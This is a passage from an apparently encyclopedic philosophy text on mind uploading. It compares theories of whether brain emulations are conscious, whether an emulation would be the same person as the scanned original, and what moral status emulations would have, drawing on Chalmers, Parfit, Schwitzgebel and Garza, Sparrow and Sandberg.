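The other theories give simpler answers. On Pelczar's view, an emulation needs only the right inputs and outputs to be conscious. Under integrated information theory, the answer depends on the machine that runs the network rather than on the network itself. Under biological naturalism, neither is conscious because neither is alive. The table lists the verdicts, assuming that each system would behave exactly like the person it copies.

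| Theory | Lookup table | Predictive neural emulator | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output functionalism (Pelczar) | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Functionalism about inner organisation (Chalmers) | No reason to think so | Only if it shares the brain's organisation in enough detail | Conscious | Conscious |
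| Searle's view | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Only if the hardware has the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Next to nothing, on an ordinary computer | Next to nothing, on an ordinary computer | Next to nothing | Possibly conscious, if the physical connections match |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Not conscious | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless the hardware is also lifelike in the relevant ways |

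## Arguments about whether an emulation is the same person as the original

Even if a faithful emulation would be conscious, someone about to have her brain scanned might wonder whether she would live on as the emulation or whether it would be somebody else with her memories. Suppose that on Monday technicians scan the brain of a woman called Ana without harming it, and she goes home. On Tuesday they use the scan to start an emulation, which believes it is Ana and seems to remember lying in the scanner a moment ago. On Wednesday they start a second emulation from the same scan. Even if both emulations are conscious and both are persons, as this section assumes, either could still be a different person from Ana.

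### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. His principle of organizational invariance implies that the twin has the same kind of experiences as he does, because they have the same organisation. But if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. The principle therefore cannot show that an emulation *is* the person whose brain it copies.

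Likeness isn't necessary for being the same person either. Ana at fifty differs from Ana at ten in size, knowledge and temper, but she is the same person. An account of personal identity has to identify some connection across time that holds between the girl and the woman but not between Chalmers and his twin.

Numerical identity also follows two rules. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. If *a* is *b*, anything true of *a* at a given moment is also true of *b* at that moment. Suppose the Tuesday emulation is Ana. The woman who went home is surely Ana as well, so by the first rule she is the emulation. But on Tuesday evening she is eating soup and the emulation is not, which breaks the second rule. The same reasoning applies to the Wednesday emulation, so at most one of the three can be Ana. Anyone whose account allows more than one to qualify must either explain why only one counts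 or accept that the account does not describe identity.

### What the main accounts imply for Ana

On biological accounts, a person lasts as long as a living organism does or, on some versions, as long as its brain does. The woman who goes home is therefore Ana, and neither emulation is, because neither is an organism or contains her brain. These accounts avoid the problem of having more than one Ana, but they face a different one. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber imagines surgeons who destroy every part of someone's body except the brain, which they keep working normally. The person continues to think, and it is hard to believe that she no longer exists, although most of the organism has been destroyed. Some biological theorists reply that the organism survives as long as its brain does.

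Psychological accounts instead base identity on memories, beliefs, intentions and character, and require later states to depend causally on earlier ones. Because memories fade, these accounts usually require only an overlapping chain of these connections. Ana at eighty may remember nothing from when she was ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. The philosopher Thomas Reid raised a similar puzzle in 1785, in reply to John Locke.

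Both emulations pass this test, because their memories and plans come from Ana's through the scan. The woman eating soup passes it too, so the test doesn't single out one of the three as Ana. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that the hope of moving into a computer depends on assuming that psychological continuity is all there is to a person's survival. Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, defends that assumption by arguing that a person is something a body does, which a computer could carry on doing.

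Some psychological theorists exclude the emulations by requiring the same brain to sustain the mental life throughout. Weber calls this the narrow view and thinks it has the best claim to be the standard one. Others let any causal route count and add the closest-continuer rule as a tie-breaker. Under this rule, Ana is whichever later being has the closest relation to her, provided the relation is close enough. The woman who goes home clearly has the closest relation. But if the scan had destroyed Ana's brain, the only emulation running on Tuesday would be Ana, and on Wednesday a second would start with an equally good claim. Either the Tuesday emulation would stop being Ana because of something that happened in another machine, or it would remain Ana only because an operator happened to start it first. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on such facts,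 which have nothing to do with the survivor.

Other accounts tie a person to a stream of experience. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, reports a thought experiment by Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne with two machines. One copies the contents of a mind (its memories, beliefs and character) from brain to brain, and the other redirects the flow of consciousness. If someone uses only the copying machine to exchange your memories with Smith's, Dainton and Bayne think that you stay where your stream is and wake up with Smith's memories. Ana's scanner copies the contents of her mind but doesn't redirect her stream. Her experience of lying in the scanner continues into her experience of getting up, so on these accounts she is the woman who goes home, and each emulation has its own stream.

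This account has trouble with dreamless sleep. If Ana sleeps without dreaming, her stream of consciousness stops, and something has to connect her experiences before and after. One candidate is the brain's continuing capacity for experience. But defenders then have to explain why that capacity must stay in one brain, since supporters of uploading will claim that the scan preserves it.

### Branching

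None of these accounts allows Ana to live on in more than one place. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend one that does, and refer readers to Michael Cerullo's 2015 version. On Cerullo's account, consciousness continues wherever there is continuity of psychological structure, and it can continue along several branches. Ana therefore has three successors, and the woman at home, despite having the original body, has no better claim than the emulations to be the continuation of the woman who was scanned.

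The split happens at Monday's scan, which fixes what the emulations will remember, rather than when the operator starts them. All three remember a contract Ana signed on Sunday, but only the woman at home remembers a promise made on Monday evening. The Wednesday emulation is not a later stage of the Tuesday one and does not remember the Tuesday emulation's first day.

*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, from Carboncopies, an organisation that Koene founded, applies the idea of branching to experience. On this view, the original stream of consciousness branches into two that share the same past, so the emulation's memory of breakfast on Monday is as genuine as the woman's. The paper rejects the usual picture, in which the original stream stays in the old brain and an unrelated one begins in the machine.

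Under the rules of identity, a branching theorist cannot say that all three *are* Ana in the ordinary sense and also that they are distinct from one another. "Continues as" has to be a relation more like "is an ancestor of", which one person can have to several others. Another solution is to treat a person as a type, like a novel, and particular brains and computers as its tokens, or copies. Burning one copy of a novel does not destroy the novel. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading loses the token but argues that it preserves the type, and that this may be worth the loss.

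The comparison with novels works less well for Ana than for someone whose scan is destructive. Wiley and Koene apply it only to copies that do not coexist, and Ana's do. If the Wednesday emulation burns its virtual hand, the woman at home feels nothing. Their experiences also differ more every day, so after a year it would be odd to call them copies of one work. Anyone who says that Ana survives as a type still has to say which token Ana she should expect to wake up as.

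| Account | The woman who goes home | The two emulations | If the scan had destroyed Ana's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Ana | Not Ana | Ana is dead |
| Psychological, same brain required | Ana | Not Ana | Ana is dead |
| Psychological, with the closest-continuer rule | Ana | Not Ana | The Tuesday emulation is Ana, at least until Wednesday |
| Continuity of consciousness | Ana | Not Ana | Ana is dead, unless her stream can cross the gap |
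| Branching | Continues Ana | Both continue Ana | Both continue Ana |

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who hope to survive have reason to care about psychological connection and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. In one of his cases, the two halves of a brain go on working in separate bodies. The two resulting people cannot both be the original, for the same reason that Ana's successors cannot all be Ana. Yet it would be strange to treat the operation as an ordinary death, since either half alone would have been enough for survival. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and two later people at once.

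Ana's case gives a similar result. Suppose the scan had destroyed her brain and the operator had started only the Tuesday emulation. Psychological theorists who accept any causal route from brain to emulation would say that she had survived. Starting another emulation on Wednesday would change nothing inside the first one, nor how its memories came from her brain. If the second start means that neither emulation is Ana, the first is no longer her but still has everything else it had on Tuesday. It is then hard to say what she has lost that she had reason to want.

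This would affect what Ana should dread. Suppose she learns on Sunday that the Tuesday emulation will suffer a painful accident on Thursday. If identity is what matters, and the emulation is not her, she should pity it as she would a stranger. On Parfit's view, she has much the same reason to fear its pain as to fear pain in her own body, because relation R links her to both. By Thursday the woman at home no longer has that reason, because the emulation grew out of the person she was on Monday and its experiences since then do not lead to hers.

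An opponent can reverse this reasoning, as in an argument Chalmers sets out. After a harmless scan, the original person is still there, so the emulation is not her. If it is not her then, it is not her when the scan destroys her brain either, because the destruction adds nothing to the emulation. Ana could conclude that a single emulation never gave her what she wanted, so adding a second took nothing away. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as a split in which the person survives twice. But he admits this raises an uncomfortable question about rights. Most people would say that Ana's house belongs to the woman who went home, but it's not obvious why if she and the emulations all count as Ana's survivors.

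Parfit's conclusion may also disappoint enthusiasts for uploading. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people who want to use technology to become more than human rely on conflicting views of identity. Their reasons for wanting to survive in a new form make sense only if identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological patterns, because on Parfit's argument survival matters only if there is such a fact. But their reasons for thinking they could survive this way assume that identity is just a matter of those patterns. Ana could take Parfit to have shown that an emulation is as good as survival, or that survival was never as valuable as she thought. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, accordingly asks separately whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us into a computer.

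Gottlieb agrees with Parfit that psychological connections are needed for what matters, but he assumes that each of us is fundamentally a subject of experience, who persists through a continuous stream. He says that beings like us cannot remain the same person without remaining the same subject. If the emulation is a new subject, its memories of Ana's life do not make it the same person as Ana, and she need not fear its accident as her own. Gottlieb does not argue for his assumption about subjects, so his view is more an alternative to Parfit's than a refutation of it.

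### Gradual replacement and scan-and-copy

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel safer about gradual replacement. Chalmers extends his replacement argument from experience to identity. He imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. If no single operation ends the man's existence, the man with the fully artificial brain at the end is the man who began. Anyone who says that a particular operation does end it may have to accept that replacing a single neuron could be fatal. Chalmers adds that if the patient stays awake throughout and his consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, there is a single stream of consciousness, which is very strong evidence of a single person.

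Wiley and Koene argue that it is inconsistent to trust this procedure and reject destructive scan-and-copy. They compare both with an imaginary third procedure in which tiny devices study all the neurons and then take over from them in the same instant:

1. Destructive scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement deserve the same verdict, because they differ only in how far the new brain is from the old one.
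2. Instantaneous and slow replacement deserve the same verdict, because they differ only in speed.
3. Therefore slow replacement and scan-and-copy deserve the same verdict.

The argument rests on the stipulation that every procedure works perfectly and produces the same physical network of artificial neurons, down to the last atom. It therefore doesn't cover an emulation that runs as software on an ordinary computer, or a scan that leaves the original alive. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish whether Ana is either of the emulations.

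The stipulation also makes the conclusion seem easier to reach than it is. Two brains can be identical in every atom but have different histories, and who someone is can depend on their history. If an exact duplicate of Ana formed by chance on a distant planet, nobody would think that she had travelled there. Weber makes the general point that a future being with no causal link to someone is not even a candidate for being that person. The open question is whether the particular differences in the two premises matter.

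In support of the first premise, Wiley and Koene observe that even replacement inside the skull involves some distance, since an artificial neuron sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces. A rule that allowed a move of microns but not metres would be arbitrary. They add that these shifts total hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain, but that sum proves little, because each cell's function still moves only microns. They also suggest that minds have no location at all. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI*, deny this because minds cause people to act in the physical world, whereas a program may be an abstract thing outside space and time.

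The premise doesn't need either claim, because distance alone is a poor reason to deny that someone has survived. Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) objects that the worry about copying was never really about distance, and this seems right. People are troubled because the old brain stops and a separately built one starts. But this also happens in instantaneous replacement, so the first premise still holds, and people who distrust scan-and-copy should distrust instantaneous replacement as well.

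The second premise is weaker. Wiley and Koene ask how fast neurons would have to be replaced for a safe procedure to become fatal. Replacing the whole brain in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in a day would mean about a million. A sharp limit between safe and fatal speeds looks arbitrary. If survival instead declined gradually with speed, physically identical brains would contain different mixtures of an old person and a new one. They conclude that the simplest theory is one in which speed doesn't matter.

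Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for everything else. A tree can exchange all its cells over the years and remain the same tree, but if new cells replaced all the old ones in an instant, the result would be a new tree. He explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier state brings about its later state. In slow replacement, the established parts do most to produce the next state at each step, and new parts become established by working alongside them, whereas in instantaneous replacement the new parts produce the next state by themselves.

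Weber illustrates the idea with an object of 100 parts in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 parts are established after ten units. The figure falls to 85 at five parts per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all 100 change at once. The three units are an assumption, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would have to work in a brain before it counted as part of it. The model also has no natural cut-off, since each extra part per unit lowers the figure by three. Weber accepts this and suggests that identity may be complete above some threshold and unclear below it, though he admits that unclear survival is much harder to accept for ourselves than for trees.

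So he still faces the problem of arbitrary limits, but he shows that Wiley and Koene face it too unless they treat persons differently from trees and cars, which they would have to justify separately. Speed matters for persons on the narrow psychological view of identity, which requires one continuing brain. It probably doesn't matter on a view that allows any causal route, and Wiley and Koene's conclusion then follows. As they acknowledge, someone can also accept their conclusion and decide that neither procedure preserves the person. Chalmers and Weber would both choose the gradual procedure, but neither claims to have proved that it is safe.

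### Wang's dilemma

Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues that uploading fails whether or not the emulation is conscious. An emulation without consciousness would preserve nothing worth continuing, and if the emulation is conscious, Wang writes, "that consciousness belongs to 'it', no longer to 'me'".

The second half of the dilemma rests on mortal computation, computation that depends on one physical system and ends when that system does. Wang says it constantly uses energy to keep itself going, its settings develop through the history of one piece of hardware and are useless in any other, and it wears out irreversibly. He thinks consciousness is a process of this kind, so an emulation would be conscious only if it had these features, and its consciousness would then be tied to its own hardware and history.

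Wang applies this to slow replacement too. He argues that each chip removes a little of the organisation that made the original brain that particular brain, until the surgeons have built another subject in its place. He thinks ordinary cell turnover is harmless because a living brain maintains and repairs itself and absorbs the changes. Weber also distinguishes changes that a brain can absorb from changes that amount to a new brain, but he thinks a brain can absorb the replacement of a neuron with a working silicon one.

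The evidence for mortal computation is weak. Wang notes that the brain uses much less energy in deep anaesthesia and coma, which suggests that consciousness in brains depends on metabolism. But every running computer also uses energy and eventually wears out. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about hardware-bound settings, which Wang supports largely with the analogy that an experience always belongs to a particular subject, much as these settings belong to a particular device.

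A branching theorist would accept that the emulation's consciousness is its own. On Tuesday the emulation and the woman at home have separate experiences, and neither can feel the other's. But the emulation's consciousness could still be a continuation of Ana's, because in a split every branch has its own experiences and all of them share the same past. Wang's contrast between "it" and "me" assumes that Ana can have only one successor, which branching theorists deny. He could answer that Ana's experiences were hers because of the physical process in her brain, which no scan passes on. But that is the original dispute between physical and psychological accounts, and it gives someone who favours the psychological side no new reason to change her mind.

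Wang's claim about engineering is a more serious problem for the branching theorist. Like Schneider and Mandik, he doubts that silicon parts could do everything neurons do, at least for long. If he is right, the emulations would gradually stop remembering and reacting as Ana would have, even in the same circumstances. They might then fail to meet the branching theorist's own standard, for a reason researchers could observe.

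### A new person

If the pessimists are right and Ana is only the woman who went home, the emulations are not Ana. They might still be able to reason, make plans, understand a promise and recognise themselves as the same individual from one day to the next. Chalmers's twin is a person although he is not Chalmers, and a newborn child becomes a person without being anyone who lived before.

According to Gottlieb, people who hold that each of us is fundamentally an animal can still accept that some persons are not animals, and that a person could be wholly digital. They deny only that one of *us* could become such a person.

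Gottlieb himself distinguishes a subject of experience from a person, whom others can hold responsible and who has reason to care about her own future. He imagines that John dies and that his stream of experience continues in an afterlife, where he can form no beliefs, desires or memories and cannot notice or report what he feels. Gottlieb says this being is still John but no longer a person, and that John had no self-interested reason to care what would happen to it. Critics object that John would dread an afterlife full of pain. Gottlieb replies that pain may hurt only if one wants it to stop, and this being cannot want anything. His reply depends on a disputed theory of pain, and many people will find it hard to believe. In a second case, a machine wipes a murderer's entire psychology while his stream of experience continues, and he becomes a gentle man with no memory of the crime. Gottlieb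 says he is the same subject but a different person, and that nobody should blame him for the murder.

Ana's emulations would be the reverse of the murderer, because they would have her psychology but, if each has a new stream, would be new subjects. They would have beliefs, intentions and access to their own experiences, which Gottlieb requires of a person and John lacks in the afterlife. Gottlieb leaves open, however, whether beings fundamentally unlike us could be persons. If the Tuesday emulation is a new person, it was never a child, though it seems to remember Ana's childhood, and mostly accurately. If Ana stole something on Sunday, it will feel guilty about a theft that somebody else committed.

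## Arguments about whether an emulation has the moral status of a person

Ana's two emulations can make plans, ask for favours and object when an operator talks of deleting them. Whether anyone owes them what people owe one another depends on what gives a being moral status. Philosophers have proposed several grounds for it. These give the same answer for nearly every healthy adult human, so people seldom have to choose between them, but they give different answers for newborn babies, apes and emulations.

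### Four grounds of moral status

One ground for moral status is sentience. If the Tuesday emulation's toothache hurts, there is a reason to stop it for the emulation's sake. Whether it hurts depends on which theory of consciousness is right. But mice are sentient too, so anyone who gives people a higher status than mice has to base the difference on something besides sentience.

Many accounts also count self-awareness and rational agency. Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* describes one such view, which he attributes to the philosopher Peter Singer and others. On this view, the capacity for pleasure and pain gives a being some claim on us, and the claim grows stronger the more the being is aware of itself as existing over time, has projects of its own and can reason. Ana's emulations do well by this standard because a faithful emulation reasons and plans as she does, but a newborn baby does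 badly. The view implies that it may sometimes be right to save an adult chimpanzee rather than a baby with brain damage, and many people reject it for that reason.

Basing moral status on species membership avoids this result, since the baby is as human as anyone. The emulations are not members of the species, because they have no cells or biological parents. However, being human could be enough for full moral status without being necessary for it. Only the claim that it is necessary counts against an emulation, and that claim would equally permit people to torture a conscious, intelligent alien.

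The last ground is relationships. People commonly think they owe more to their families than to neighbours, and more to neighbours than to distant strangers. If moral status depended only on relationships, the Tuesday emulation would have less of it if Ana's husband refused its calls than if he welcomed it, and a friendless emulation would have hardly any. The same would be true of a friendless human, so relationships work better as a reason for owing someone extra than as the whole basis of moral status.

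### The no-relevant-difference argument

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza try to reach a conclusion without choosing between these grounds. They consider "human-grade" AI, meaning AI with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering, and argue as follows:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
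2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. Therefore, some possible AIs deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary. The same premise supports equality among humans, because differences in skin colour or ancestry don't justify treating people unequally. The dispute is about the second premise, which Schwitzgebel and Garza deliberately keep weak. It requires only that some AI *could* be relevantly like us, and that AI might not be an emulation. Applying the argument to the Tuesday emulation requires the further claim that a faithful emulation does not differ from Ana in any relevant respect. Anyone who rejects this claim should be able to name a relevant difference.

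Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. A body or a type of hardware would then matter only if it affected what a being thinks and feels or how it relates to others. They argue that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status already fit this proposal, and that science fiction about robots and simulated people leads thoughtful readers to accept it. The appeal to science fiction is weak support in the case of emulations. Readers usually know that the robot in a story has feelings, which is what people would dispute about an emulation.

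### Material, origin and dependence

The most obvious difference between Ana and her emulations is what they are made of. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that replacing a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to her psychology would not reduce her rights, and that she would still have them if surgeons repeated the step until her whole brain was artificial. This resembles Chalmers's replacement argument, but it assumes that her experience survives the replacements, which Chalmers tries to prove. It therefore gives Searle and Seth no reason to change their minds, but it challenges anyone who grants that an emulation is conscious and still denies it rights because it runs on silicon.

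An emulation's origin is another possible reason to deny it the moral status of a person. Its maker might claim that, because he built it, it has no complaint if he later switches it off. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-grade mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner decides he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. He tells the robot that it owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. The boy had eight happy years, and his parents would never have had him if they had expected to pay for his upbringing until he was eighteen. Few people would think this excuses them. A creator cannot simply undo the decision to create someone who can suffer and who expects a future, so the robot's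 origin gives its owner more obligations rather than fewer.

The comparison applies to emulations, with one complication. Parents and robot-builders choose to make a new individual, whereas the technicians who ran Ana's scan did not design her emulations' characters, which came from fifty years of Ana's life. If anything, this weakens the technicians' claim to have made the emulations, but they are still responsible for starting them.

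An emulation also depends on whoever runs it for electricity and for everything it sees and hears. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats the vulnerability of conscious emulations as an ethical problem in its own right. Dependence is no reason for lower moral status, since a newborn or a patient under anaesthetic depends on others just as completely. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god, because that person could cause disasters, raise the dead or return the world to an earlier save point. They conclude that the person would probably also have a god's duty to prevent needless suffering.

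### Copies and deletion

Copyability is the hardest difference to dismiss. If an operator can restore an emulation from a backup, destroying it may seem less serious than killing a human being. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that engineers could make some AIs as unique and fragile as people. Their conclusion holds if even one such AI is possible, but the reply doesn't apply to Ana's emulations, which are easy to copy.

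They are less certain about beings that can be duplicated. Suppose one being splits into five, each with all the earlier memories, and ten minutes later someone kills one of them. That seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split. But an artificial twin who could expect another thousand years of life might lose more by dying than an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left. So the ease of copying might change how bad a particular death is without showing that artificial lives matter less in general.

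In 2013 Scott Aaronson, a critic of integrated information theory, suggested that killing is wrong because it destroys something irreplaceable, which would also explain why it is wrong to hunt a species to extinction or burn a great library. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would be as bad as murder. If other copies existed, deletion would at worst be more like damaging property, because someone could restore the emulation.

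One objection is that this view values a mind for its rarity. Suppose that only the Tuesday emulation exists and it begs an operator not to delete it. The operator starts an exact copy in another building and then deletes the first emulation anyway. The first emulation's fear and its plans for the next day are unchanged, yet on this view a grave wrong has become a minor one. Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin raises the same difficulty, because the twin's survival would be no defence for someone who murdered Chalmers. The loss of a person is bad for that person as well as for others, whereas the loss of a library is bad only for its readers, because books have no interest of their own in continuing to exist.

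Aaronson's suggestion is more plausible for a file that nobody is running, which has no fears or plans at the time. It also fits a case described by Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports his view that an emulation might risk its life, die, and be restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup was made. Sandberg calls this a partial death and thinks it may not be as bad as an ordinary one. The loss resembles an hour of amnesia if the backup is an hour old, but includes a decade of friendships and changes of mind if it is ten years old. The comparison with amnesia is imperfect because an amnesiac's life continues, while the deleted emulation stops. How much that matters depends on whether one should care about identity or Parfit's relation R, and even relation R does not link the deleted emulation's last hour to the restored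 emulation.

Copying causes a separate problem for anything that people receive in equal shares. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into a million people on 1 November. Each of them claims unemployment benefit and votes the next day, and on 3 November they merge back into one being, having collected a million payments and elected their preferred candidate. Emulations could split like this, though not necessarily merge. Sandberg raises the same worry about elections, and asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy and how the copies should divide the original's property. These problems are good reasons to rethink how votes and benefits work, but not to think that a copy's pain matters less.

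### Faces, remorse and the Turing Triage Test

Sparrow would reject the starting point of these arguments, that being a person is a matter of having the right properties. He asks the reader to imagine a hospital that has lost most of its power, where the senior medical officer has to choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later, the batteries of the hospital's diagnostic AI begin to fail. The AI, which can converse as well as any human, starts to draw the electricity that is keeping the surviving patient alive. Switching it off will permanently destroy its circuits, and it pleads with her to let it go on existing. Sparrow proposes the Turing Triage Test, under which machines will have the moral status of persons when choosing between the AI and the patient is the same kind of dilemma as choosing between the two patients.

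Sparrow argues that if personhood depended on capacities such as reasoning and self-awareness, machines would eventually do more than pass the test. Engineers could keep improving these capacities until the officer would always be obliged to save the machine. He thinks this conclusion is so hard to believe that it refutes the capacity view. But a defender of that view can treat rationality as a threshold, so that everyone above it has equal status. A faithful emulation of Ana would in any case have only Ana's abilities. The officer would then face a dilemma, which is less obviously absurd than a duty to let the patient die.

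Sparrow's own account draws on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein, Peter Winch and Raimond Gaita. On this account, a person is a being about whom it makes sense to feel remorse, grief and sympathy. Someone who let a patient die might see the patient's face in dreams for years, and we would understand why. Sparrow thinks we do not infer that other people have inner lives. When someone cracks his head, we wince before forming any theory about him. Sparrow follows Winch in calling this response "an attitude towards a soul", and says it depends on living bodies and expressive faces.

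Sparrow argues that people cannot sustain this attitude toward a machine. Suppose a machine looks like a filing cabinet with lights on the front, and an engineer explains which patterns of light mean pain and which mean happiness. People adjust their behaviour to spare it pain. The engineer then says she was reading the wrong manual. At that point, he thinks, people have no way to tell what the machine really feels, or whether it feels anything.

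He would almost certainly say that a virtual body is not enough. Suppose that the Tuesday emulation appears on a screen with Ana's face, and the brain model's motor signals make it frown and weep. The emulation then has the expressive features he asks for, but he also requires creatures of "flesh and blood". He says that even androids that nobody could tell from humans by looking would fail, because anyone who learned that they were artefacts would begin to doubt their feelings. A face on a screen is further from flesh and blood than an android is.

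However, the filing cabinet example fits an emulation badly. An engineer decided what the cabinet's lights mean, whereas Ana's emulation weeps when it grieves because it copies that connection from her brain. Technicians might wire the motor signals to the wrong virtual muscles, but they could find the mistake by comparing the emulation with recordings of Ana. We still couldn't tell from its face whether it feels anything. In a footnote, Sparrow leaves open whether "organic" AIs might pass his test. He suspects that the answer would depend partly on whether they were individuals with unique histories or replaceable manufactured units. Ana's emulations are a little of both, since their memories come from one woman's life but an operator can replace any emulation from a file.

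Sparrow disagrees most directly with Schwitzgebel and Garza about what people should do when they discover that someone is artificial. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some members have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. They think it would be a cruel mistake to demote these people after the discovery, whereas Sparrow thinks it would force everyone to reconsider. Schwitzgebel and Garza also distrust judgments based on appearance. Schwitzgebel once watched ASIMO, Honda's small humanoid robot, dance and joke at Disneyland. By the end he thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he assumes that it feels no more than a laptop does. A conscious emulation in a virtual world with a poor display might get too little sympathy for equally superficial reasons.

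Sparrow could answer that he is describing what our concept of a person involves, not using faces as evidence of an inner life. But some people cannot move their faces at all because of illness or injury, and they are plainly still persons. He could reply that they belong to a kind of creature that normally has an expressive face. They would then count as persons because of the kind they belong to, and his view would face the same difficulties as basing moral status on species.

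### A mind that is self-aware but feels nothing

An emulation might be self-aware without being sentient. If integrated information theory or biological naturalism is right, Ana's emulation on an ordinary computer could think about its own beliefs, regret its decisions and make plans for its old age without experiencing anything. A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, discusses whether such a mind would have any moral status. It notes that discussions of moral status usually start from healthy adult humans, who are both self-aware and conscious, so they give little guidance about which of the two matters. It adds that putting such a mind in a situation it dislikes seems bad, but that this can't be because of how the situation feels, since the mind doesn't feel anything.

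One reader of the post objected that disliking something is partly a feeling, so a mind with no feelings cannot dislike anything. Another imagined that someone tortures you for a day and then gives you a pill that erases the memory. When you hear about it the next morning, you are angry and afraid and never want it to happen again, although you have no idea what it was like. The reader concluded that some harm is not a matter of experience. The post's author replied that hearing the news might itself cause conscious distress, in which case the example does not show that a being without experience can be harmed.

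Whether an emulation that feels nothing has moral status depends on what moral status is based on. If sentience is necessary, deleting the emulation is no more wrong than deleting a spreadsheet. If rational agency is enough, the emulation is a person, because it can give reasons, keep a promise and refuse consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sapience might be a separate basis for moral status, which would allow this. The answer is less clear on the view that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Ana might want her daughter to be happy after Ana's own death, and many people think it matters whether that wish comes true, even though Ana will never know. But Ana was conscious when she formed the wish, so her case does not show that the wishes of a being that has never felt anything also count.

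Even on the generous views, the unfeeling emulation would have fewer interests than Ana. It asks a doctor to treat its toothache because it falsely believes that the tooth hurts, so treatment would spare it no suffering. Its wish to finish a book or keep a promise doesn't depend on such a mistake, so if any of its interests count, that wish has a stronger claim to count than its wish for treatment.

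### Sandberg's principle of analogy

People may have to decide how to treat emulations long before anyone settles these questions, and they will probably face the decision with animals first. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how researchers treat virtual animals. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg suggested assuming that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the original. Researchers should therefore hesitate to perform an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too painful for a real one.

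Live Science quotes Sandberg's argument that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" when someone pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. This argument concerns the person doing the pinching, so it would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. His main argument concerns the mouse. He expects no agreement or easy proof on whether software can suffer, so he recommends taking precautions. Researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave the systems that produce pain out of the model, though leaving them out would make the emulation less faithful and useless for studying pain.

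Sandberg extends the precaution to emulated people, whom he thinks others should treat well even if they doubt that emulations feel anything. He also thinks that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have a duty to look after. The analogy is less helpful when an emulation can do things that its original cannot. Living mice cannot be restored to their state before an injury, so the rules for treating them don't cover whether restoring an emulated mouse makes up for its pain. Sandberg leaves open whether a human emulation could volunteer for a lethal experiment knowing that a backup would replace it.

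### The costs of being wrong

Erring on the side of caution is good advice only if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe the dangers of both. If people wrongly deny that a conscious being has moral status, they may commit slavery and murder without knowing it. If they wrongly grant moral status, they may sacrifice human beings for things that have no interests. For example, a ship's passenger might rescue a robot that is crying for help and let a stranger drown.

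A simple calculation shows when the precaution makes sense. Let p be the probability that the emulation has the moral status in question, D the harm of wrongly denying it some protection, and G the harm of wrongly granting that protection. Granting it does less expected harm if

pD > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + D).

If wrongly withholding a virtual painkiller from an emulation would be 99 times as bad as wrongly supplying it, a probability above 1% that the emulation is a person is enough to justify supplying it. If the officer in Sparrow's hospital has to choose between the patient and an emulation, the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, so she should save the emulation only if she thinks it is more likely than not to be a person. The same uncertainty can therefore justify sparing an emulation pain but not giving it an equal claim to the hospital's electricity.

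The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows p. If an operator started a million copies of Ana's emulation, even a 1% chance that they were persons would seem to outweigh the life of one patient who is certainly a person, but most people would be reluctant to let the patient die on that basis. They might also distrust an operator who made the copies to win the argument.

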